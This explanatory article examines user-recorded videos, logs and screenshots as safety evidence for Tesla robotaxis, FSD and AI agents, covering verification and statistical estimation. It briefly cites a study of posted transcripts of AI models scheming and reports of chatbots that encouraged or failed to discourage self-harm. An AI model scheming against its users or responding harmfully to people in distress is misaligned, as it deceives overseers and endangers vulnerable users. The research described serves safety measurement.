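# User-recorded failures as safety evidence for self-driving cars and AI agents

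## What users record, and what a recording could prove

User-recorded evidence of an AI system's failures is video, logs, screenshots or written accounts from users or bystanders, rather than from the company or a tester it hired. For self-driving cars, it is mostly phone and dashboard footage. For AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools, it is mostly posted records of what the agent did. This evidence can reach a regulator within a day, but what it proves is harder to determine and depends heavily on the claim it is used to support.

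Tesla's robotaxi launch in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 is a well-documented case. Tesla ran roughly 10 to 20 Model Y cars, each with an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat and nobody behind the wheel. It sold rides for $4.20 to handpicked passengers, according to Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025). Most were investors and online influencers who liked the company, and they posted hours of footage of uneventful driving along with the mistakes.

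The clip most news outlets picked up came from Rob Maurer, an investor who used to host a Tesla podcast. His car entered an intersection in a left-turn lane with its turn signal on. The steering wheel wobbled, and the car went straight into a lane for oncoming traffic, then crossed a double yellow line to get back. A driver behind honked. Reuters reported that the car spent about 6 seconds in the wrong lane, while CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) reported 10. Maurer said there were no vehicles in sight, "so this wasn't a safety issue".

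Other guests recorded their cars speeding. Sawyer Merritt, another Tesla investor, posted video of his car going 35 mph just after a 30 mph sign, and the YouTuber Herbert Ong said on a livestream that his was going 39 in a 35 mph zone, according to The Star's *Tesla robotaxi incidents draw scrutiny from US safety agency* (2025). Ong called that "perfect" because it matched the traffic. Two riders who pressed the button to pull over came to a stop in the middle of the road. Ed Niedermeyer, who wrote a book about Tesla and was not a guest, posted a video of a robotaxi braking hard twice as it passed stopped police cars.

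The Independent reported in *Tesla’s Robotaxi rollout has started* that at least a dozen clips of mistakes were circulating within three days. In the same article, Merritt reported 20 rides without any issues, evidently not counting the speeding.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, contacted Tesla the day after the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*, quotes the agency as saying it was gathering more information from the manufacturer. This was the kind of inquiry that often goes no further, though several outlets called it an investigation. The city of Austin said it had received no safety incident reports about the cars that weekend.

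Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Reuters he had not expected so many videos of bad driving on the first day. Alain Kornhauser of Princeton, also speaking to Reuters, thought the cars had handled the situations very well, likely better than good human drivers. They disagreed partly because Koopman was reacting to the number of videos, while Kornhauser was judging how the cars drove in them.

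### Who is driving

The meaning of a video of a car in the wrong lane depends on whether a human was supposed to be supervising. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page for its rule on reporting crashes, makes this distinction using a scale of 0 to 5 from the engineering society SAE. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to act at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which customers use in their own cars, is at this level. An automated driving system (ADS), which covers Levels 3 to 5, is designed to do the whole driving task without a driver's involvement, within set conditions such as a particular part of a city.

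Responsibility is divided in the same way. At Level 2 the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened an investigation of FSD. The driver is responsible even when the software makes the mistake. One owner complained to NHTSA that FSD had ignored a clearly marked left-turn-only lane, and said the police report put the owner at fault as the driver.

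Texas's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator whenever the system is on. Any traffic citation goes to the vehicle's owner or to the company the state has authorized to run the vehicle. The previous law treated the driving system's owner as the operator for traffic-law purposes. A passenger filming from the back seat is not responsible under either version.

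The Austin cars did not fit clearly into either category. Tesla presented the software as an unsupervised version of FSD, yet an employee sat in front, and Fortune (2025) found it unclear what influence these monitors had over the car, or whether remote staff sometimes drove it. One monitor pressed a button to stop the car when a delivery truck ahead began backing up, and another took control as the car tried to park very close to the vehicle next to it.

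A takeover, also called a disengagement, is when a human takes control back from the system. Takeovers are awkward as evidence because a recording cannot show what would have happened without them. If the monitor presses stop and the car hits nothing, the car might have stopped anyway. Newer vehicles remove part of this ambiguity. Tesla's Cybercab, in commercial service in Austin since 3 September 2026, has no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so nobody on board can take over in the ordinary way.

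AI agents raise the same question of who is in charge, with less settled vocabulary. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards institute, describes them as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions affecting real-world systems. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, decline to pick one definition and instead require four properties:

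- autonomy, meaning that the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user
- goal complexity, which in practice means at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions
- direct action on its environment, with write access to a computer
- generality across related tasks

The third property matters most here because an agent can delete files itself, whereas a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output. Users' involvement also varies. Some work alongside the agent or approve its steps, while others only observe, so a posted failure may or may not involve a human who could have stopped it.

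### What the recordings look like

The forms differ in what they capture.

| Form | Usually captures | Usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin video | The road ahead, the car's display, the people inside | Pedal and steering inputs, any remote commands |
| Dashcam video | The road and surrounding traffic | Whether automation was on |
| Bystander video | The car's path among other road users | Who or what was driving, and the lead-up |
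| Written complaint | Conditions, warnings and aftermath as the owner remembers them | Anything that would let an outsider check the account |
| Agent log | Commands and results in sequence | Whatever the user cut, and sometimes the original instructions |
| Screenshot | One chosen moment, often with the user's commentary | What came before and after |
| Share link | A long stretch of a chatbot conversation on the provider's own site | Agent work outside the chat |

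*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of transcripts posted on X, argues that share links are highly reliable because users cannot doctor them. Screenshots are easier to fake, but they can show agents working outside a chat window. Even a genuine link does not establish whether the user steered the model towards the behaviour.

Longer videos are also more useful because viewers can check what led up to a mistake, which a ten-second excerpt would not allow. Maurer posted his entire ride, a 22-minute video with the error at 7:21, as heise online noted in *Too fast, in the wrong lane, etc*.

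### Four claims a recording might support

People use clips like Maurer's to argue for quite different things. In rising order of difficulty, the claims are:

1. Existence: this failure can happen.
2. Recurrence: it happens again under conditions one can identify.
3. Rate: it happens so many times per mile, ride or agent session.
4. Comparison: one system or version is safer than another.

A single recording can show that a type of failure occurs, provided that the place and date are right, the footage is unaltered, the system was on and no human caused the error. Reuters confirmed the locations of at least 11 of the Austin videos, but not who was steering. Maurer's car may have corrected itself, as Engadget suggested in *Tesla's first robotaxi rides are already running into a few bumps* (2025), or a Tesla employee may have stepped in. Tesla holds the vehicle log, which would help settle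 this because it records the car's controls and whether automation was on.

An existence claim also needs a standard for what counts as failure. Under traffic law, crossing a double yellow line is a failure even on an empty road. If the standard is harm, Maurer's argument has some merit. It is better to set the standard before watching the clips, because riders who like the product will tend to choose the lenient one.

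Existence claims are most useful against blanket denials. In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief told investors that the unsupervised fleet had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). Weeks later a Reddit user posted video of an Austin robotaxi, with passengers aboard and an empty front seat, steering into flexible plastic bollards that had stood there since early 2024, according to Motor1. One clip is enough to challenge a claim of zero incidents, but this clip does not quite refute Tesla's, because the incident may have come after the miles Tesla was counting and because Tesla decides what "notable" means.

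Showing that a failure recurs takes several cases with something in common, or a deliberate attempt to reproduce it in the same place on the same software. Maurer's clip suggests a condition to look for, a marked turn-only lane at an intersection, but it can't show whether the failure was due to the lane markings, the map, the software version or chance. NHTSA's October 2025 file on FSD adds some evidence of recurrence, listing 4 company crash reports, 6 owner complaints and 1 media report of cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane, along with a larger group of cases in which cars entered opposing lanes.

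Maurer's car did both of these things. But the file concerns supervised FSD in customers' cars, and the media reports NHTSA lists as sources do not include the Austin launch clips. The match makes Maurer's error look less like a fluke, but it does not show a shared cause.

The same file has a better example of recurrence from Joppa, Maryland, where several cars on FSD ran a red light at one intersection. NHTSA wrote that the problem "may be repeatable" there. Tesla has since taken action on that intersection, so a driver who tested it now might find nothing wrong. A claim that a failure recurs applies to a particular version of the software and may no longer be true after the next update.

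Estimating a failure rate requires knowing the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred. It also requires the reporting probability, the chance that a failure is noticed, recorded, published and found by whoever is counting. Tesla's Austin launch is about as favourable a case as user evidence offers, because the fleet was tiny and the passengers had come to film. Tesla published no first-day figures, but Fortune spotted a screen showing 112 rides and 499 miles in a photograph of the company's control room.

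If Maurer's was the only opposing-lane error in those 499 miles, and such errors occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one per 90 miles to one per 20,000 miles, a factor of more than 200. This interval doesn't account for any riders who saw the same kind of error and posted nothing.

More data narrows the interval but doesn't fix the reporting problem. A crowd-sourced project found a critical disengagement about every 340 miles on FSD version 13.2.9, according to Fortune (2025). This figure has a mileage denominator, but volunteers supplied the data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly separate two uses of agent transcripts. They review individual cases to show that a behaviour exists in the real world, and they use the totals to study how *reports* of it change over time.

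A comparison needs two rates based on the same definition of an event and similar driving conditions. This is hard even with official crash counts. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 robotaxi miles in Austin by 14 crashes and got one crash per 57,000 miles. How that compares with human drivers depends on the benchmark. The robotaxi crash rate is about four times Tesla's own figure for the average American driver, a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and more than eight times a figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, which Fortune attributes to NHTSA.

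Who caused each crash also matters. When Tesla later released its descriptions of 17 crashes, Electrek judged in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. Counting only at-fault crashes would be reasonable if the human figure also left out crashes that other people caused.

Clips are a much weaker basis for comparison than any of this. Over two years, Austin officials had logged dozens of cases in which residents and authorities reported that robotaxis from Waymo and Cruise, two other operators, blocked traffic or failed to respond to police directions. Differences between that log and a Reddit list of Tesla videos would mostly reflect how the complaints were collected.

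The same difficulty applies to Tesla's newer Cybercab. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in its first two months of service. NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so the count alone is not enough to tell whether the Cybercab is safer than the Model Y robotaxis that Maurer and the others filmed.

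## Why counting failure clips does not give a failure rate

Knowing how far the Cybercabs had driven would turn their eight crashes into a rough crash rate, because companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA. Nobody has to post a video. For clips, mileage supplies only one of the two missing numbers in this basic model:

expected clips = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) break down counts of AI incidents in the same way. They borrow the idea from epidemiology, where researchers often count cases of a disease without knowing how many people were exposed to the pathogen or how many sick people saw a doctor.

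### From a failure to a clip

A failure is counted only if someone notices it, records it and posts the clip, and the person counting then finds the clip. The reporting probability is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each given that the earlier steps happened. If these probabilities are 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%, 1% of failures are counted.

People are more likely to notice failures when the technology is new to them. Passengers watch the road on their first robotaxi ride, but by the fiftieth they are probably looking at their phones. A failure that causes harm is hard to miss, but people may not realize that automation was involved. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had never connected to the software. Lambert identifies such crashes by matching heavily redacted federal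 reports to local news stories about seemingly ordinary accidents, a method described in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

To film a failure by phone, someone must already have the phone in their hand. A dashcam that runs all the time doesn't depend on this, so a city with more dashcams will produce more clips of the same driving. Agent logs also don't depend on someone being ready to record, as long as the user keeps them.

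Motives matter most when people decide whether to post. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, reports that in July 2025 Joe Tegtmeyer was riding in an Austin robotaxi that tried to cross a railway line as a train approached, and the safety monitor had to stop it. Tegtmeyer posted about it, but described "a little bit of work that still needs to be polished up" and argued for adding more cars. An owner that loyal might not bother to post a smaller mistake. Money from views gives people a reason to post dramatic failures and impressive drives, but little reason to post the dull errors in between.

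Finally, news coverage makes some clips much easier to find than others. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) note in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that robotaxi incidents get disproportionate media attention compared with uneventful miles. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, reports that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. For AI agents, the counts in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) depend on who publishes, so a company with a mature disclosure programme shows up more than one that discloses little.

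### How the counts mislead

Suppose two self-driving systems have the following records.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 1,000 miles |
| Failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of failures that users post | 1% | 0.5% |
| Clips | 100 | 50 |

System B fails ten times as often per mile as System A but has half as many clips. Dividing by mileage puts them in the right order, with five clips per million miles for B and one for A. But the gap is fivefold instead of tenfold, because B's users post half as large a share of failures as A's users do. If they posted less than a tenth of the share that A's users post, B would look safer even after dividing by mileage.

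Trends in clip counts have the same problem. If exposure doubles and each failure becomes 1.5 times as likely to be counted, clips will triple with no change in the failure rate. Greater exposure alone can have the same effect. Tesla owners drove 670 million miles on FSD in 2023 and 2.25 billion in 2024, according to Briefly's *Tesla owners surpass 8 billion miles driven on FSD Supervised*. If the failure rate and the probability of reporting stayed constant, the number of clips should have more than tripled. A rise in posted agent failures is ambiguous for the same reason.

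The number of reported failures can rise even while the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where US users sought support about them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers also estimated, mostly from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, that the number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million and the number with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

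These estimates are rough because they depend on other chatbots and their users behaving like ChatGPT and its users. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. Most of the remaining weight went to "unclassifiable".

### Estimating what nobody posted

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging some animals, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch has tags. This method, capture-recapture, also works on failures if two sources collect them separately. Say a Reddit list has 60 failures and a city's complaint log has 40, with 12 in both. The Reddit list caught 12 of the city's 40, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all failures, there were 200:

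estimated total = first source × second source ÷ shared reports = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two sources contain 88 distinct failures, so the estimate implies another 112 that appear in neither. Because the sources share so few reports, chance strongly affects the estimate. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 191 failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 117 to 265.

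The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a failure's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. Viral cases break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose 8 of the 12 shared cases went viral and were certain to reach both lists. Without them, the lists have 52 and 32 failures with 4 in common, which implies a total of 416, and adding the 8 back makes 424. The original estimate would have missed more than half of the failures. Sources that cover different neighbourhoods make the estimate too high, because they share few cases however thorough they are. Failures that nobody could have noticed appear in neither source, so the method cannot account for them.

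Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on runs where the true number of actions was known. The test replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while crashing the components that relayed their logs, and a separate ledger kept the true count, which ranged from 316 to 353 actions per run. The 95% interval calculated from two activity logs that lost records in the same outages contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were on average 54 actions too low.

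Theodoro got much better results by comparing those logs with a third record, the state the agents had left their environment in. The interval then contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly from around the time the laptop went to sleep or was running on battery. Counting those runs as misses lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

The width of an interval may not reveal that an estimate is bad. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose more of the actions that were not visible in the final state. When this loss was a fifth higher, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

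For user clips, this is a reason to pair sources that miss failures for different reasons. A subreddit and the log that Austin officials kept are a more promising pair than a subreddit and a YouTube compilation, which are nearly the same source. Someone would still have to match the reports correctly, without counting one failure twice because it appears in two videos or merging two failures because they happened at the same junction. In one of Theodoro's simulated settings, matching actions by what they did rather than by an exact identifier cut the interval's success rate from 95% to 40%.

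With more than two sources, analysts can allow for some kinds of dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates how many deadly incidents no system reported, based on which systems reported each known incident.

### Ratios that cancel the reporting probability

Drug regulators have to work with reports of side effects that doctors and patients send in voluntarily. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the mix of reports instead of the totals:

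PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of a particular failure for one system, b is the number of its other reports, and c and d are the same counts for the comparison systems. Suppose 15 of System B's 50 clips show a car entering an opposing lane, compared with 10 of System A's 100. The PRR is 30% ÷ 10%, or 3. A common rule in drug safety is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This example meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared of 9.6.

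B's users post half as often as A's, but that doesn't affect the ratio as long as they are half as likely to post *every* type of failure. This assumption fails if, for example, a news story prompts people to look for clips of B in the wrong lane.

Even when the assumption holds, the PRR does not measure the overall failure rate. In this example, the clips represent 1,000 opposing-lane failures in A's 100 million miles and 3,000 in B's 10 million. B's rate of these failures per mile is therefore 30 times A's, although the PRR is only 3. If A and B had the same mix of failures, the PRR would be 1 for every type, but B would still fail ten times as often per mile.

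Another option is to compare the same fleet before and after a software update:

rate ratio = (clips after ÷ miles after) ÷ (clips before ÷ miles before)

With 40 clips in the 2 million miles before the update and 20 in the 2 million miles after, the ratio of the later clip rate to the earlier one is 0.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. This is evidence of improvement only if people were equally likely to post a failure in both periods. Updates tend to change how likely people are to post, because owners take the new version to difficult junctions, film the results and lose interest a few weeks later.

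Failure rates are also comparable only if driving conditions stay the same. Non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42% in its October 2026 report, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. If FSD fails five times as often per mile off the highway, this shift would raise the average failure rate by 10%, enough to hide a modest improvement. Nebot and Berrio Perez warn that early rollouts can also favour easier roads, better weather and more attentive users, which would make a new version look safer at first.

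### Bounds from assumed reporting probabilities

The bluntest method is to assume a range for the reporting probability and divide:

failures = clips ÷ reporting probability

If users post between 0.1% and 10% of System A's failures, its 100 clips represent between 1,000 and 100,000 failures. The failure rate is then between one per 100,000 miles and one per 1,000 miles, which is too wide a range to be very useful. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and this range spans exactly two. The minimum number of failures is more certain, because 100 distinct, verified clips mean at least 100 failures.

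Bounds are more helpful for comparisons. B has five times as many clips per mile as A, so B fails more often unless its failures are at least five times as likely to reach the count. If the two reporting probabilities differ by at most a factor of three, B fails between 1.7 and 15 times as often as A. This range depends on the factor of three being correct, which could be checked by counting how many crashes from an official source have a matching clip. That would give a reporting probability for crashes, but near misses, in which the car almost causes harm, probably have a much lower one.

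### Volunteer drive trackers

A better approach is to record the uneventful drives too. The best-known attempt for Tesla is the FSD Community Tracker, the crowd-sourced project that produced the figure of one critical disengagement per 340 miles. Elias Martinez, one of the earliest FSD testers, hosts it. Hetzner reported that volunteers log problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload the records later.

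The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement as critical if it involves a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ordinary wrong-lane errors and discourtesy to other drivers are non-critical. Lightly tapping the accelerator to nudge the car along doesn't count as a disengagement.

Volunteers who log every drive don't choose which failures to publish, and their logs include the mileage needed to calculate a failure rate. But who volunteers, where they drive and how soon they take over from the car still affect which failures are recorded.

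*The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog post with tracker data up to June 2026, gives these figures by software version:

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 |

For version 14 as a whole, the post gives about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement. The blogger attributes most of the drop after 14.1 to a small early sample. Only a small early-access group had 14.1, while 14.2 came with a free trial for compatible cars across North America. When a version has few miles, a single critical disengagement can halve its figure.

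This explanation is plausible, but the post's statistics don't support it as well as the blogger thinks. The text describes the confidence interval for 14.1 as extremely wide, but the chart's code sets it at 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would require about 20,000 critical disengagements over almost 200 million miles, which is not believable for a small group of volunteers.

Version 13 showed a milder form of the same decline. Electrek reported that highway miles between disengagements fell from 723 to 624 as the tracker's mileage nearly doubled. The trend also depends on the starting point. Fortune (2025) found that progress on highways looked much more linear without early 12.5 builds, which ran older highway software.

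The contributors are not typical drivers. The blogger found data for 387 testers and describes them as mostly experienced, motivated FSD users in North America. The project recognises its top contributors every week, and its glossary defines a rank based on the share of drives with no disengagement. This gives contributors a reason to log many miles, and perhaps to favour easy ones. Enthusiasts may also wait longer before taking over. Many Tesla fans and shareholders dismiss the tracker, according to Electrek, although Elon Musk has twice shared its data approvingly.

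One of the blogger's two checks for changes in who was contributing was to exclude testers with less than 50 miles. This changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. But 50 miles is only a few trips, so many newcomers would pass the filter.

The second check followed 17 testers from version 13 to version 14, and their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average. Following the same people is a good idea, but this group includes only testers who had a critical disengagement on both versions. The comparison therefore leaves out anyone who went from some to none or from none to some.

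The nearly fourfold gain from version 13.2 to versions 14.2 and 14.3 is probably too large to come only from a change in who volunteered. The absolute figures are less reliable, and an average owner could easily see a different rate.

Automatic data collection would remove the volunteer's judgement about what to log. In April 2026 Teslascope, a data service for Tesla owners, opened a public dashboard using data from subscribers who had opted in, according to Basenor's *Teslascope Launches Public FSD Metrics Dashboard for V14.3.1* (2026). The dashboard shows how much of their driving owners do on each version of FSD. This measures use rather than failure, because it doesn't distinguish an owner who switches FSD off to enjoy a mountain road from one who switches it off to avoid a truck.

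### Clips of good drives

Selection can also make a system look safer than it is. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes a lidar salesman from Washington whose Model 3 had gone 20,000 miles without his intervening.

The rule of three is the usual way to interpret a record with no failures. If no failures occur in n miles, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. At a constant failure rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so any higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. For 20,000 miles without an intervention, the upper limit on the rate is about one intervention per 6,700 miles.

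But the rule applies to driving chosen before the result was known, and this drive made the news because it was clean. At the tracker's rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, an owner has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of driving 20,000 miles without one. Among 100,000 owners who drove that far, three or four would avoid one by luck. The real number would be higher, because some people drive mostly on easy roads.

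Tesla has made such streaks easier to share. FSD version 14.3.3 displays the miles since the last intervention, according to the fan site Tesla Oracle. The counter might also tempt drivers to put off taking over.

The rule of three works better for company test miles, provided the company reports all of them. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence about FSD, lists 793,000 test miles in eight European countries with no collisions due to the software's performance. The rule gives an upper limit of one such collision per 264,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average US driver has about one major collision per 700,000 miles, so the test miles are too few to show that FSD matches that rate. The limit also depends on Tesla's judgement about which collisions were due to the software.

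Deaths are so rare that autonomous cars would have to drive very long distances to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculates that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, demonstrating that would take about 11 billion miles, and the test would still have only an 80% chance of succeeding. Reported crashes are far more common than deaths, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show a crash rate no higher than the human one.

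Fleets are now much larger than 100 cars. According to Briefly, FSD owners drove 4.25 billion miles in 2025, but a human was supervising, so those miles test the driver and the software together.

All of these calculations also assume that every failure is recorded. If only a fraction p is, the limit becomes 3/(n × p). Suppose a system drives 1 million miles, users post 1% of failures, and no failure clips appear. This is equivalent to only 10,000 fully observed miles without a failure, so the system could still be failing once every 3,300 miles.

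## How a single recording is checked

A hundred clips show at least a hundred failures only if someone has checked each one. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is a standard guide to such checks for human rights investigators, who build cases from videos posted online. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office first released it in 2020. The protocol separates verification into three parts: the source (who posted this, and could they have filmed it?), the file (has anyone altered it?) and the content (does it fit the claimed place, time and event?).

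Under the protocol, investigators also preserve a post before analysing it, because the user may delete it. They save the page, its address and the time of collection. They also compute a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it.

Videos of self-driving cars raise further questions, such as whether software was driving and which version it was.

### Is the footage genuine?

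In April 2026 an Instagram user posted a video of a squirrel spinning on top of a Waymo. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Squirrel Spinning On Top Of Waymo Car*, found a faint AI watermark in one corner and gibberish on two street signs. A detection tool also rated the video 100% likely to be AI-generated.

Better fakes won't have gibberish signs, and the presence or absence of a watermark is weak evidence. Tools for removing watermarks are easy to find, according to 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*. People can also add watermarks, as Annie Lab (2025) noted about a fake video of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole, which carried the logo of Google's video generator, Veo. Someone could paste a logo onto a real crash video to discredit it.

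Asking a chatbot whether a video is AI-generated is not a reliable check. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, showed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. Without watermarks, the chatbots failed to identify 78–95% of the videos as AI-generated, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). Even with watermarks, Grok failed 30% of the time and attributed one video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist. The test dates from January 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

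Chinese police have published more cases of fake car crashes than anyone else in this area. 千龙网's *编造智驾事故、AI生成假车祸视频* (2026) lists all 14 cases of online rumours about businesses that they announced in August 2026. Two involved AI-generated videos of crashes. It is still easier to make up a crash in words, and three cases involved invented claims that self-driving systems had hit people or other cars, with no mention of footage.

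Police also acted against two men who had said that a carmaker's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes the crackdown as an effort to protect businesses. Police don't explain in the notices how they established that the claims were false, so the notices are better evidence that fakes exist than that any particular claim was fake. In a separate case, the carmaker Xiaomi reported two users for AI-generated videos of its cars crashing. One got seven days' detention and the other a fine, according to the Beijing Daily's *2人AI生成小米虚假车祸视频被罚* (2026).

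Content credentials are meant to prove where a file came from, instead of leaving people to guess from its appearance. They follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a signed record of what made the file and how it was edited. The record includes a hash of the content, so software can detect later changes.

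A valid credential from a camera is good evidence that the file came from that device and that nobody has altered it since. But the scene could still be fake, because someone could have pointed the camera at a screen. A missing credential means very little, because many cameras don't attach one and platforms often remove it when a user uploads a video. An article in the AI Incident Database notes that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a watermark nor a credential.

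For most clips the best evidence is therefore the original file, together with a second recording from someone who doesn't know the first person.

### Where and when?

A video that people shared in July 2025 as showing two crashed Tesla robotaxis in Austin actually showed Waymos in Phoenix, as LatestLY reported. The person filming says so in the video, and Waymo confirmed the collision.

When nobody says where a recording was made, investigators try to locate it by matching fixed features such as buildings, signs and lane markings to satellite and street-level images. This is called geolocation, and it works well for cars because roads are thoroughly photographed.

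Dates are harder to establish. The upload time gives the latest possible date, and an object in the shot can give the earliest. For example, the Austin robotaxi clip shows plastic bollards, so it can't be from before early 2024. Shadows and weather narrow the range further. The original file usually contains a date and sometimes GPS coordinates, although clocks can be wrong and users can edit this metadata. An uncertainty of a month may not matter for the location, but it can make it impossible to determine which software version was running.

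### Was the automation on?

In September 2025, a genuine video of a Waymo driving across a Los Angeles golf course circulated with the comment that Tesla's FSD "would never do such a thing". Waymo replied that a human had been driving the car to prepare for an event there. Tereszcuk (2025), in *Self-Driving Waymo Car Did NOT Drive Onto A Golf Course*, contacted the golf course several times but got no answer. Waymo's explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the company's own statement.

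Video from inside a car can show the display, which indicates whether automation is on. The YouTuber Mark Rober filmed a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, driving through a wall painted to look like a road. Techyes recounts that viewers accused Rober of faking the test because the display lacked the usual Autopilot graphics at impact. Rober then posted raw footage showing that Autopilot had been on a few seconds before the impact.

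In the raw footage, Autopilot switched off 17 frames before impact. Futurism quotes Rober as saying that he didn't know why and hadn't touched either pedal. At 30 frames per second, that is just over half a second before impact, too late for a driver to do much. A checker should therefore ask whether the system was on in the period leading up to the crash, rather than at impact. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers systems in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

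Footage from a second camera can correct a mistake about who was in the car. After a Tesla crash killed two people in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, local police believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. But the owner's home security camera had recorded the owner getting into that seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). The footage couldn't show whether the owner stayed there. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US crash investigator, later examined the steering wheel and the car's crash recorder and concluded that both front seats were occupied at the time of the crash (NTSB, 2021).

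Investigators also tested the same type of car at the crash site. Autopilot needs both its cruise control and its automatic steering to be on (NTSB, 2021). The cruise control would engage on that road, but the steering wouldn't. Anyone with the right car and software can run this kind of test, and it can rule out a claim without the original car's data.

### Which software version?

The simplest way to show which software a car was running is to film its software screen in the same continuous shot as the drive. In *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025), the fan site Tesla Oracle criticized Rober for not showing the FSD version or saying which onboard computer the car had. It also reported a Tesla owner's retest in which version 13 stopped for a painted wall and version 12 did not.

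If that result is right, "Teslas drive through painted walls" was true of some cars and false of others in the same month. The retest doesn't isolate the effect of the software, though. Tesla released version 13 only for its newer computer, so better hardware could explain some of the difference. And Rober tested Autopilot, a different product from FSD.

### What did the driver do?

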